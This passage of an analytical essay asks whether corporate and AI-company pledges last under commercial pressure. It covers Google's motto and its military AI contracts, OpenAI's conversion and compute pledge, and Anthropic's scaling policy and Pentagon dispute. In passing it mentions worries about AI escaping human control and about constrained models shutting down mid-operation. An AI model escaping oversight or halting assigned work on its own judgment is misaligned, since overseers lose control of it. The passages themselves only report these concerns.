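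B Lab's old scoring system, which required 80 points for certification, offers another possible test of whether certification changes what companies do. Researchers could compare companies that scored just below 80 with those that scored just above, since the two groups should be much alike except for the certificate. If their treatment of workers diverged over the next few years, certification would be the likely cause. The test would work only if companies could not adjust their answers to get just above 80, and many probably could. The 2025 standards abolish the total score, so researchers could run the test only on older data.

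Other studies of certified companies have mostly examined financial performance. Congdon and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bradley and Krapels, which found that certified companies perform no worse than similar ones and sometimes better. The report's acknowledgements list Bradley and Krapels as affiliated with B Lab. A 2021 study links certification to faster revenue growth. These results suggest that companies can afford certification, but not that it made them treat workers, customers or neighbours any better.

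### Etsy and Danone under investor pressure

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, listed its shares in 2015 as a certified B Corp. It told investors that companies should use their power "to create social good". In the third quarter of 2016 it had $88 million in revenue but made a loss of $2.5 million, and investors grew impatient. An activist fund bought shares and pressed for change. In 2017 the board replaced the chief executive, and the company laid off 8% of its staff.

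B Lab's rules also required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to keep its B Corp certification. Etsy gave up the certification in late 2017. At the time, Delaware law still required a supermajority shareholder vote to convert and gave dissenting shareholders the right to be bought out, so keeping the certification would have been harder than it would be now.

Etsy never became a PBC, though Fisch and Davidoff Solomon present it as evidence that market forces can easily defeat the PBC form. Its B Corp certification did not protect its leaders from impatient shareholders, and the company could drop the certification when it became inconvenient. It is unknown whether a PBC's legal duty would have made any difference. Etsy might have laid off staff under any legal form, since a company that keeps losing money eventually cannot pay them.

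Their other example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, has the same problem. It was not a benefit corporation when Unilever bought it in 2000. They note that it had promised 7.5% of its pre-tax profits to its charitable foundation, and that Unilever gave the foundation $2.8 million in 2015, about 0.5% of the brand's revenue. The 7.5% is a share of profit and the 0.5% a share of revenue, so comparing them doesn't show that the donated share fell. At a pre-tax profit margin of 6.7%, the two would be the same amount.

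The French food company Danone is a better test because it did adopt a legal form. A 2019 French law lets a company become a *société à mission*, or mission company, by writing a purpose and social and environmental goals into its articles. A committee that includes at least one employee monitors progress, and an independent body checks the results. If the company falls short, any interested person, not just a shareholder, can go to court, but the court can only order the company to stop calling itself a mission company.

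Danone's shareholders approved the change in June 2020 with more than 99% of the vote. Emmanuel Faber, its chair and chief executive, told them they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist most closely associated with shareholder primacy. That November he announced a plan to cut up to 2,000 jobs. Danone's shares had done worse than those of rivals such as Nestlé, and two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, campaigned for new leadership. The board removed Faber in March 2021.

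The investors did not ask Danone to give up its status as a mission company, and it kept that status under Faber's successor. Faber's critics could also point to weak sales and to his serving as both chairman and chief executive, so his removal was not simply a rejection of the mission. Faber himself had planned to cut jobs, which shows that the legal form did not protect workers even while its main champion was in charge.

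The 99% vote for the mission turned out to be a poor guide to how patient shareholders would be when profits disappointed them. They did not have to give up any returns when they approved it. The committee and the independent body could report on whether Danone was meeting its goals, but neither had any say in who ran the company.

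## Google's motto and its pledge on weapons

Unlike Danone's purpose, Google's best-known promise, "Don't be evil", was not written into the company's articles or monitored by a committee. An engineer suggested it at a meeting, and employees were still quoting it against their managers more than 25 years later. In 2018 employees also won a much more specific pledge about weapons and surveillance, which Google has since deleted, though it has kept the motto.

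### "Don't be evil" from 2000 to 2018

Paul Buchheit, the engineer who later created Gmail, proposed "Don't be evil" around 2000, when staff met to draw up a list of company values. He later said he wanted something that would be hard to remove once it was on the list. He also meant it as a jab at competitors he thought exploited their users.

The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, presented the motto to investors in a 2004 letter that accompanied Google's stock market listing. They wrote that a company that does good things for the world would serve its shareholders better in the long term, even if it gave up some short-term gains. Their main example was search, where Google would not sell places in its results and would label its advertisements. Page and Brin also kept shares with ten votes each, which still gave them slightly more than half of the votes in 2025. Outside shareholders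 therefore never had the power over Google's leaders that investors had at Etsy and Danone.

In 2015 Google reorganized under a new parent company, Alphabet, which told employees in its code of conduct to "do the right thing". Google kept a separate code for its own staff, with a preface that still opened with "Don't be evil", although 9to5Google describes the reorganization as dropping the motto almost entirely. In spring 2018 Google rewrote the preface to refer to "Google's values" and left the motto only in the code's last line. The new version is dated 5 April 2018, but an archived copy from 4 May still has the old text, so Google probably published the change in May.

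In the version dated 17 January 2024, which was online in July 2026, Google's code of conduct still ends by telling staff "don't be evil" and asking them to speak up if they see something that isn't right. Many people came to believe that Google had deleted the motto, and Nusca (2025), in *Google’s AI views evolve in an ‘increasingly complex geopolitical landscape’*, a *Fortune* newsletter, wrongly called the line "dead and buried for about seven years".

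Google did delete its explanation of the motto. The old preface said the motto meant giving users good products and unbiased access to information, following the law, acting honourably and treating co-workers with respect. An employee who objected to a project could compare it with that list. Since 2018 employees and managers have each had to define evil for themselves, which makes it even harder to show that the company has broken its word.

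### Censored search in China

Google opened a Chinese version of its search engine in January 2006 and removed results that the government wanted hidden. Executives argued that limited search was better for Chinese users than none. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to break into the Gmail accounts of human rights activists. The company said it would stop censoring results, and in March it began sending Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

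This decision is the best evidence that the motto could cost Google revenue. China provided only a small part of Google's revenue, but it already had more internet users than any other country, and Google was giving up most of its chance to sell them advertising. Brin, who had spent his early childhood in the Soviet Union, pushed for the decision.

But Google had the same motto throughout the four years it censored results. It left only after hackers attacked it in 2010, which gave it a reason unrelated to its values. It was also a distant second to a local rival, Baidu, so a company with no motto might have left too.

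In 2017 Google began work on returning to China with Dragonfly, a search app that would block forbidden websites and searches on subjects such as human rights. One prototype linked each search to the user's phone number. Most employees learned about the project from press reports in August 2018. About 1,400 of them signed a letter demanding more say over the ethics of their work, and several resigned. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended Dragonfly as an experiment, but in July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had ended it.

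An app that hid results on human rights would plainly have failed to give users "unbiased access to information", the first meaning of the motto listed in Google's old preface. Google removed that passage while Dragonfly was under way, although there is no evidence that the removal and the project were connected. Managers started the project despite the motto. Once employees found out, they stopped it, or at least made it much harder to continue. Politicians of both US parties and human rights groups helped them, so the motto was at most part of the reason.

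### Project Maven and the exclusions of 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When Google's staff discovered in early 2018 that the company was working on it, more than 4,600 signed a petition against the contract and at least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot. The signers cited "Don't be evil" as one of the things that set Google apart, and they rejected the argument that similar work by Microsoft and Amazon justified the contract.

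In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published a set of AI principles, in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It also ruled out technology that went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

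Maven was worth only a few million dollars to Google at the time, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* (2026). But leaked emails suggested that managers had hoped the work would grow to as much as $250 million a year, so withdrawing may have cost Google far more than the initial contract. The data analysis company Palantir took over Maven, which has since grown to $13 billion. Google's decision changed what Google did, but it probably changed little for people under the drones, which still had software.

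A more expensive test came in October 2018, when Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so its chance of winning may have been small. If that chance was 5%, for example, Google gave up expected revenue of $500 million, which is still far more than it gave up by leaving Maven.

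### Employees who treated the motto as a contract term

In 2019 three Google engineers, Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke, helped circulate a petition asking the company not to work for US Customs and Border Protection. Google fired them that November, saying they had broken its data security rules, which they denied. In November 2021 they sued in a California court, arguing that "Don't be evil" was part of their employment contract.

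Google requires employees to follow its code of conduct and can dismiss them for breaking it, so the three reasoned that the code should bind Google too. They had followed the code's last line by speaking up about something they thought was wrong, and Google had fired them for it.

A judge would have had to decide whether Google could dismiss someone for doing what its code asked, not whether working for a border agency is evil. The three dismissed employees would still have had to prove that this was why they lost their jobs. They would also have had to persuade the court that such a general phrase was a promise, because courts usually treat broad statements of corporate values as aspirations.

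No court appears to have ruled on whether the motto was binding, and nobody has shown that a company's motto can be enforced. A victory for the employees would have had wide consequences, because it would have given employees a power that benefit corporation laws reserve for shareholders.

### Why Google removed its exclusions

On 4 February 2025, Google published new AI principles without the list of applications it would not pursue. The privacy group EPIC called the removal a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The new principles still include a commitment to international law and human rights.

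Demis Hassabis, head of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced the change with James Manyika, a senior vice president. In passages that Nusca quotes, they described a "global competition" for leadership in AI. They said democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

Hassabis gave Axios more reasons (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). He said that Western democratic values were under threat and that capable AI models were now available to everybody. He wanted Google to help defend against cyberattacks and biological attacks, but he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

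These are serious reasons for working with governments, but they do not explain why Google had to remove the exclusions. Google said in 2018 that it would work with armed forces on cybersecurity, and the old list did not prevent it from defending hospitals against hackers or laboratories against theft. The wide availability of AI is a better argument, because one company's refusal makes less difference if any army can download a good model. But Google's refusal also made less difference in the case of Maven, which Palantir took over, and Google still withdrew in 2018.

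Hassabis also denied a reversal. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he told Axios. In April 2025, Perrigo (2025) asked him whether he had compromised, in a *Time* interview titled *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed not to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes, but it was now selling that technology to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis replied that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said their foundation had always been that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

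He was partly right. Google's 2018 list of applications it would not pursue began with such a test, for technology that posed a material risk of harm. But the list also had separate items for weapons and some surveillance, which Google promised to refuse outright. After February 2025 it weighed benefits against harm for those too. An outsider can check whether a company that rules out weapons is building them, but it is much harder to check whether a company has honestly judged that a weapon's benefits outweigh its harm, since the company does the judging and rarely publishes its reasoning.

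The four pledges in this history have ended up in different positions.

| Pledge | What it ruled out | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't be evil", about 2000 | Nothing specific | Last line of the code of conduct |
| Condition of DeepMind's sale, 2014 | Military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | Dropped |
| Google's AI principles, 2018 | Weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms | Exclusions dropped in February 2025 |
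| Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, 2018, which DeepMind signed | Taking part in or supporting their development or use | No announced withdrawal; critics say Google has broken it |

Buchheit had hoped for a value that would be hard to take out. Google found the motto easier to keep than the exclusions, probably because the motto did not block any particular contract.

### The contract for classified networks

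Google began moving back towards military work well before it changed its principles. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, called Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. The Next Web reports that by March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents to the Pentagon's workforce of three million on unclassified systems.

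The next step was to allow Google's AI on classified networks, which the military uses for work such as planning missions and choosing targets. In April 2026, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), Google signed the deal on 27 April.

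Google has signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The contract says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

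The phrase "should not" is much weaker than the promise Google made in 2018. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, who pointed out that "should not", unlike "shall not", imposes no enforceable obligation. The contract also doesn't define "appropriate" oversight. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so Google would not normally see what the military asks its models to do. Even a strict ban would therefore have been hard to police without some form of inspection.

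In its defence, Google says it sells access to the same commercial models other customers use, on standard industry terms. A spokesperson told Reuters that this was a responsible way to support national security, and that the company still opposed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. On 1 May the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed Google among eight companies with such agreements.

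Google had removed the 2018 exclusions fourteen months before the contract, so it did not need to argue that the contract was compatible with them. It might have done so on the grounds that the main purpose of a general AI model is not to injure people. But the exclusions also covered how a weapon or other technology was implemented, and a model that helps to select targets could fall under that.

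There is some evidence, though, that someone at Google could still stop a weapons project after the exclusions disappeared. In February 2026, a year after that change, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, although it had advanced in the competition. It blamed a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg and described by The Next Web show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. The contest organizers had said what they wanted the technology for, whereas under a classified contract for any lawful purpose, Google's reviewers will usually have no particular use to examine.

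### Alex Turner's attempt to stop the contract

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the months before the signing trying to prevent it. His campaign began in January 2026, after federal immigration officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the officers' department. It grew when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes what he tried.

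Turner did not think mass protest would work. He guessed that Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few stars, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in his own name. Turner gathered about 250 signatures asking Dean to oppose a bad contract. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a rival AI company in a legal dispute with the Pentagon after refusing similar terms. Turner then proposed over lunch that Dean head a new review body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

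Turner had written a 25-page proposal for that body. It would have had seven members, two of them from the cloud division that sells to governments. It could have delayed a contract for up to ten days, but it could not have forbidden anything. If Pichai overruled its advice, all of Google's AI employees would have been told in a yearly report. The proposal also included binding limits on targeting people without human control. Turner sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to junior colleagues, who liked it but warned that an answer would take months. Google signed about four weeks after Turner wrote to Hassabis.

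Turner writes that senior managers had told him throughout March not to worry, because the leadership would never accept such terms. Google did not announce the contract to staff, and he learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. He left on 9 June.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner argues that Hassabis could not both remove the prohibitions and claim that the principles were unchanged. In his view, you commit to a principle in advance so that you can't talk yourself out of it later. He concludes that society can't rely on ethically motivated people standing firm, and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws.

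This account comes from one participant, Turner, who has an obvious interest in how people judge his campaign. Other reporting supports what he says about the contract terms and the staff's surprise, but not his belief that Dean never threatened to resign. Turner infers that from the lack of binding limits in the contract, though Dean could have threatened to resign and still failed to get them. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, and thinks Google should then have turned down the contract.

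Hassabis made his remark about unchanged principles a year before the contract, so it was not management's answer to this criticism, though it is sometimes read as one. Google gave a less ambitious answer in October 2026, when a spokesperson told the BBC that the company has a consistent process for reviewing government contracts, which includes following its AI principles, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report. This standard is easy to meet, since the principles no longer exclude weapons.

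In June, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Android phones, also resigned. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) takes its title from his verdict on the company. Sofia Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the contract became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Dean left in August to found a start-up, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). He has not publicly connected his departure with the Pentagon.

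Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, wrote on the day the news broke that the contract quite clearly violated the "don't be evil" motto "on many levels", in a post that Transformer quotes. He resigned in October. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle forbade her to criticize Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues were afraid to speak. Google says it prohibits retaliation and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns. Her description is hard to reconcile with Google's code of conduct, which ends by urging employees to speak up.

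### Did the motto make a difference?

Nobody can compare Google with a version of itself that had no motto. Its history can show what is possible, but not how often such pledges last, particularly as the story is famous largely because Google went back on one. The 2018 exclusions lasted six years and eight months and probably contributed to at least one expensive refusal, but management could then delete them without asking shareholders, employees or a court.

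One explanation is that the motto never affected what Google did. Under it, Google censored search and then stopped, and gave up Pentagon work and then returned to it. A commercial reason would have been enough to explain each decision. On this view, employees won in 2018 because there were thousands of them and the contract was small, and without the motto they would have worded their petition differently.

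Microsoft's experience gives some reason to doubt this. In February 2019 its employees protested against a contract worth up to $480 million to supply the US Army with headsets for use in combat. Microsoft had no comparable motto, and it kept the contract. But far fewer employees signed the protest than at Google, and the contract was much bigger, so the motto is one of several possible reasons for the different result. The motto may also have had an earlier effect, through hiring. Henderson and Van den Steen's theory predicts that people who share a company's purpose will join it and then protest or leave after a breach, and Liguori and Kirsch did so.

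A second explanation is that the motto gave employees a standard that managers had publicly accepted, and that this standard worked as long as employees could make trouble. They have since lost much of that ability. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had learned from the episode and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs have also made staff more cautious, and in 2024 Google dismissed more than two dozen people who had protested against Project Nimbus.

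A smaller share of employees signed the new letter than signed against Maven. The 4,600 who signed against Maven were about 5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees in spring 2018. The roughly 1,000 who had signed the new letter by early May 2026 were about 0.5% of the roughly 190,000 people Alphabet employed at the end of 2025. The share who objected may not have fallen as much, since some employees had never heard of the letter, and a third of the first signers asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation.

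The third explanation is that Google kept its pledge until it had too much to lose. It lost little when it left Maven. By 2026 the Pentagon was offering much larger contracts, Google's rivals had accepted the same terms, and the government had shown in its treatment of Anthropic that it would punish a company for refusing. Under the keep-or-break condition, Google now had more to lose by keeping the pledge than by breaking it.

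Some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had dropped a contract in 2018 after employees protested, the *New York Times* reported in a passage that Turner quotes. The need to reassure them may be one reason Google's terms were so permissive.

The last two explanations are compatible, but the order of events helps to separate them. Google dismissed the Nimbus protesters in April 2024 and removed its exclusions in February 2025, by which time employees had little power to object. The Pentagon did not demand that all its AI suppliers accept any lawful use until January 2026, so fear of punishment cannot explain why Google changed its principles, although the prospect of more military business can. When Google decided to sign in April 2026, the threat of punishment was real, and a staff as strong as that of 2018 might also have lost.

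Nothing in this history suggests that the motto worked without people willing to use it. Managers started Maven and Dragonfly while the motto was still at the top of Google's code of conduct, and both projects ended only after employees found out. Employees will have a much harder time finding out about Google's classified work.

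## How AI companies have treated their own pledges

Google was a search company for two decades before it made promises about AI. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI set out to build AI and publicly promised that their companies would serve more than just their investors, but several of those promises have since become expensive to keep.

### OpenAI's early promises

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders said in the announcement that they wanted to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money for computing power. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the non-profit.

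In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any rival project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. Keeping this promise would mean giving up most of OpenAI's business, and OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and shares its values. It has never announced that a rival has met these conditions.

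The clearest failure was OpenAI's promise of computing power. In July 2023 the company formed a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people who knew the team's work, that it had never received its 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

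The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it was a fixed amount, based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, OpenAI had promised 20, or 5 a year for four years. If the company was using 500 units a year by 2025, those 5 units would be 1% of the total. OpenAI seems to have fallen short of the pledge even though its growth was making it easier to keep.

In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This differed from the original pledge because work such as filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT could count towards the new one. OpenAI has not published figures that would let anyone check either pledge. The original had a number and a time limit, but only people inside the company could see where the computing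 power went, and outsiders learned of the shortfall because some of those insiders talked.

### The conditions on OpenAI's conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object. After talks with both, the company announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control, and it completed the conversion that October.

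The attorneys general obtained several conditions. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can order safety measures, including stopping the release of a model. These conditions are stricter than the balancing of interests that Delaware's PBC law requires, and they give state officials a role that the law does not.

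The conversion also ended the cap on investors' returns. Microsoft owns 27% of the new company and other investors and employees own 47%, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, which leaves the Foundation with about 26%. The article describes the Foundation's control as real "in form" but OpenAI in practice as a profit-seeking business with a charity among its owners. This understates the Foundation's control a little, since the right to remove directors is a substantial power. But at the time of the conversion, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have to overrule themselves.

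The conditions also leave room for argument about what counts as a safety question. For example, a decision to shorten testing to launch a model before a rival's is about both safety and revenue. The attorneys general have not publicly challenged such a decision, so nobody knows how firmly they would enforce the rule.

### Musk's suit, and his own company

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, sued the company, claiming it had betrayed its non-profit purpose. In May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland rejected his claims after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors found Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its founding structure. The jury's role was advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with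 OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but the judge accepted the verdict the same day. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

OpenAI won without a ruling that it had kept its promise. The deadline for suing is also a problem for anyone who relies on a company's founding purpose, because a company can move away from that purpose in small steps, as OpenAI did between 2019 and 2025. By the time those steps add up to a harm that someone can show in court, it may be too late to sue.

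Musk had meanwhile given up a similar commitment at his own AI company, xAI, which he formed in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, within months of Musk's first suit against OpenAI, and had not announced the change. The change may have made little practical difference, since almost all Nevada benefit corporations have ignored even their duty to publish a report. But the status was a public claim about whom the company served, and some people still believed it in early 2025, when it was no longer true.

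### Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a Delaware public benefit corporation. They later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The trustees mostly advise on safety policy. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. The chief executive and another senior official normally decide whether the company's assessment of a model's risks is adequate. The Trust and the board must also approve the assessment if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how the risks compare with those of rivals' models. The trustees are not publicly known to have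 overruled management.

The policy's first version, from September 2023, linked levels of AI capability to safeguards. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need better protection against misuse and theft before going further. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause.

Anthropic kept one part of this promise when it came due in May 2025, activating stricter protections, called ASL-3, mainly against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous content, which would be a pledge effect. The claim is plausible, but Anthropic is judging itself, and some rivals have introduced similar filters. Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had also made compliance easier by narrowing the matching security standard so that it no longer required protection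 against sophisticated insiders.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It gave four main reasons:

- If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.
- Tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that does not prove they would help someone build a weapon.
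- Governments have acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped in 2023, and US politics has turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the security it would eventually have needed may be impossible for one company. The research institute RAND judged that its highest standard was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

An executive put the first reason more bluntly to *TIME*, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

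Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe. The policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also say the company gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

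Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and that commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every relevant competitor can show strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In a close race between companies that keep their methods secret, neither commitment is likely to make Anthropic delay a model.

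In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals on which it will grade itself. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because the reports also cover some models the company uses only internally. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and decides what to leave out of the public version. It must bring in outside reviewers only if it both removes important information and has a model that can greatly speed up research.

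Anthropic lists three further versions of its commitments dated between 2 April and 26 May 2026, making four in about three months. Anyone judging whether the company kept its word has to say which version they mean, as with cage-free egg pledges whose deadlines companies moved.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had also signed.

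The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts. A few have commercial reasons to criticize Anthropic, among them Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company. The signatures show how widely people share the complaint, but the statement is a judgement and contains no new evidence about Anthropic's conduct.

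Anthropic did weaken its policy, but it is mostly unfair to say that it did so quietly in the February revision, since it announced and explained the revision and published the old and new texts. Some changes did get little explanation, however. Williams and Freund found that references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear risks had disappeared from the policy without a stated reason. The announcement did not mention these removals.

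*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that AI companies' safety promises are worthless, but Anthropic's actions that same week make this conclusion hard to defend.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Two days after dropping the pause, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, ruling out mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

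This position was narrower than Google's 2018 pledge. The military was already using Anthropic's models on classified networks for operational planning and cyber operations, and Amodei said he had never objected to a particular military action. He opposed domestic surveillance on principle. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he considered present AI too unreliable for them, but he thought they might one day be vital for defence. Anthropic could therefore accept such weapons in the future without contradicting him.

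Anthropic had also always kept the two excluded uses out of its military contracts, which makes the exclusions somewhat different from a promise to the public. Still, it had a clear rule, a powerful customer demanded that it drop the rule, and it knew the likely penalty because officials had threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government reserved for foreign adversaries. They carried out the threat in letters dated 3 March, making Anthropic the first American company to receive the designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March.

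The courts have disagreed so far. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August Rita Lin, a judge in California, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", in the words of Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Lin also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with it.

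On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down in the middle of a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed decisions favouring the government in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic remains excluded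 from military contracts under that law for now.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its lawsuit gives it a reason to choose a high figure, but even a tenth of that would make its refusal more expensive than Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. Refusing may also have helped it keep employees. Many joined because they cared about the dangers of AI, and some would probably have left if it had given in. Under the keep-or-break condition, that loyalty makes b large. A company with fewer such employees might have answered the Pentagon differently, and Google, which had deleted its exclusions in 2025, signed in April.

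Anthropic held to its military exclusions despite the risk to its business, but not to its commitment to pause. Pausing would have stopped its main work and let rivals overtake it. The exclusions put only one group of customers at risk, and the company could go on growing without them.

### How far companies met the White House commitments

Histories of individual companies give more weight to dramatic episodes, so audits that apply the same questions to many companies are useful. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

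*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For each indicator, a company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had complied. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

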